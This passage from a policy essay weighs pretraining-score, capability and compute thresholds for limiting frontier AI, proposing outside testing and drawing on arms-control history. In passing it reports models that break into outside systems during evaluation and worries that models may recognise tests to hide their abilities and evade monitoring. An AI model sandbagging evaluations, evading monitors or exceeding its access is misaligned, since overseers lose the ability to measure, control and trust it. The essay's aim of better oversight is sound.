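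| OpenAI model | Pretraining score, lower is better | Overall capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit based on these scores would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. The 1972 missile agreement had a similar flaw, because it limited launchers but not warheads.

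In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much AI progress a limit on pretraining would not prevent, using 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining score, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. Progress would therefore have continued at about 52% of its usual speed under a limit, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. The true figure could be higher, because companies facing a limit would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover. Ivanov also warns that the result may not hold for the leading companies' private models.

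Kaplan next objects that a company could make its score look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be brilliant at everything else.

Even honest scores are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total score of 210 before averaging. A model that splits the passage into 250 tokens scores 0.84, while one that splits it into 350 scores 0.60 and appears to have passed the limit. Dividing the total by characters instead gives both models 0.21, so this problem is easy to fix.

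Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining, though meant to make AI safer, would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own training tasks contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技.

Kaplan's objections are persuasive against a limit based on pretraining scores alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan adds overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers themselves but harder to measure.

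### What a workable threshold needs

A capability threshold needs a test that still works when models reach the threshold. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, once a standard test of knowledge. The best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to more than 90% in 2025, but errors in the questions make it hard to get much above 93% honestly, so a threshold of 95% would never have stopped anyone. Open Philanthropy warned that commitments tied to capability thresholds depend on accurate evaluations, which it thought were not on track. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which might let them hide what they can do.

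The computing power used to train a model is easier to measure than the model's capability, but it has become a poor guide to that capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer, according to 机器之心. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above that number. A rule with the same threshold would have missed most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier.

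Pretraining scores would probably work better as a trigger for outside testing than as a limit. They are available before reinforcement learning begins, and Kaplan says they can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A company whose model reached an agreed score would have to admit testers, who would measure its capability and its ability to evade monitoring at each later stage. Companies would have less reason to fake the score if reaching it led to testing instead of a halt. The testers would need to run the scoring themselves, on text the model had not seen.

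The rule would have to cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's models broke into outside systems during training and evaluation, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. The rule should also state in advance what evidence would allow a company to continue, and who would decide. Otherwise the company would make that decision itself while losing money every week it waited.

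Finally, the threshold would have to bind every developer that could soon reach it. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. American companies could begin without China as long as they were confident of their lead, but unless China joined, the limit would probably last only until a Chinese model came close to the threshold.

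### Objections

Some critics regard warnings about AI as advertising. Anthropic made its claims about AI-written code in the months before it sold shares, and Pachocki called for a slowdown days after OpenAI launched its Astra model with confident claims about its abilities. Another criticism concerns what companies do in private. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, says OpenAI executives lead lobbying for industry-friendly policies through a group called Leading the Future (Fortune, 2026).

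A claim made for commercial motives can still be true. Khrushchev boasted for political gain, but the rocket that launched Sputnik was real. Disclosures that go against the company's interests, such as scores that help its competitors, deserve more trust. Calvin himself thought OpenAI's April policy paper was a real improvement and liked its ideas on auditing and incident reporting. His example suggests judging each proposal by what it would require and checking whether the company lobbies for it.

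Warnings can also attract imitators, as Zawahiri's memorandum about germ weapons suggests. In AI, this risk comes more from criminals than from rival developers, who already know that more capable models are possible and are building them. A criminal who learns that a model can break into a hospital's computers needs only access to a similar model to attempt the same thing. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing what a model did but not how it did it. Saying nothing would leave hospitals unprepared, and criminals could still discover the capability by trying.

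The opposite complaint is that companies reveal too little for the public to make decisions. Secrecy narrowed the choices presented to Truman in 1950, and readers of METR's report could not see the evidence behind its main estimate. Companies can answer that voters need to know the conclusions but not the methods, which is roughly what advisers recommended for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. But a company has an interest in classifying too much of its information as methods. Mowshowitz reports that Calvin suspects the full METR report contained Anthropic's pretraining scores. If so, Anthropic withheld figures in early November that it was willing to publish a month later.

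Finally, the comparison with nuclear weapons may mislead. An atomic bomb has one purpose, and governments that wanted one had to build large plants to make its material, whereas private companies sell AI for thousands of purposes to anyone who can pay. Someone who reasons from Hiroshima may expect a single frightening event to lead governments to negotiate, or may assume that only a world authority could control the technology.

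The history is still relevant to AI, though those differences are good reasons not to copy nuclear treaties. The conditions used here also come from gas, germ weapons, satellites and lasers, and several of those cases involved ordinary industries. The chemical exporters who met in 1985 are a closer precedent for AI companies than Baruch and Gromyko, because they had to stop a few dangerous sales without shutting down a mostly lawful trade.
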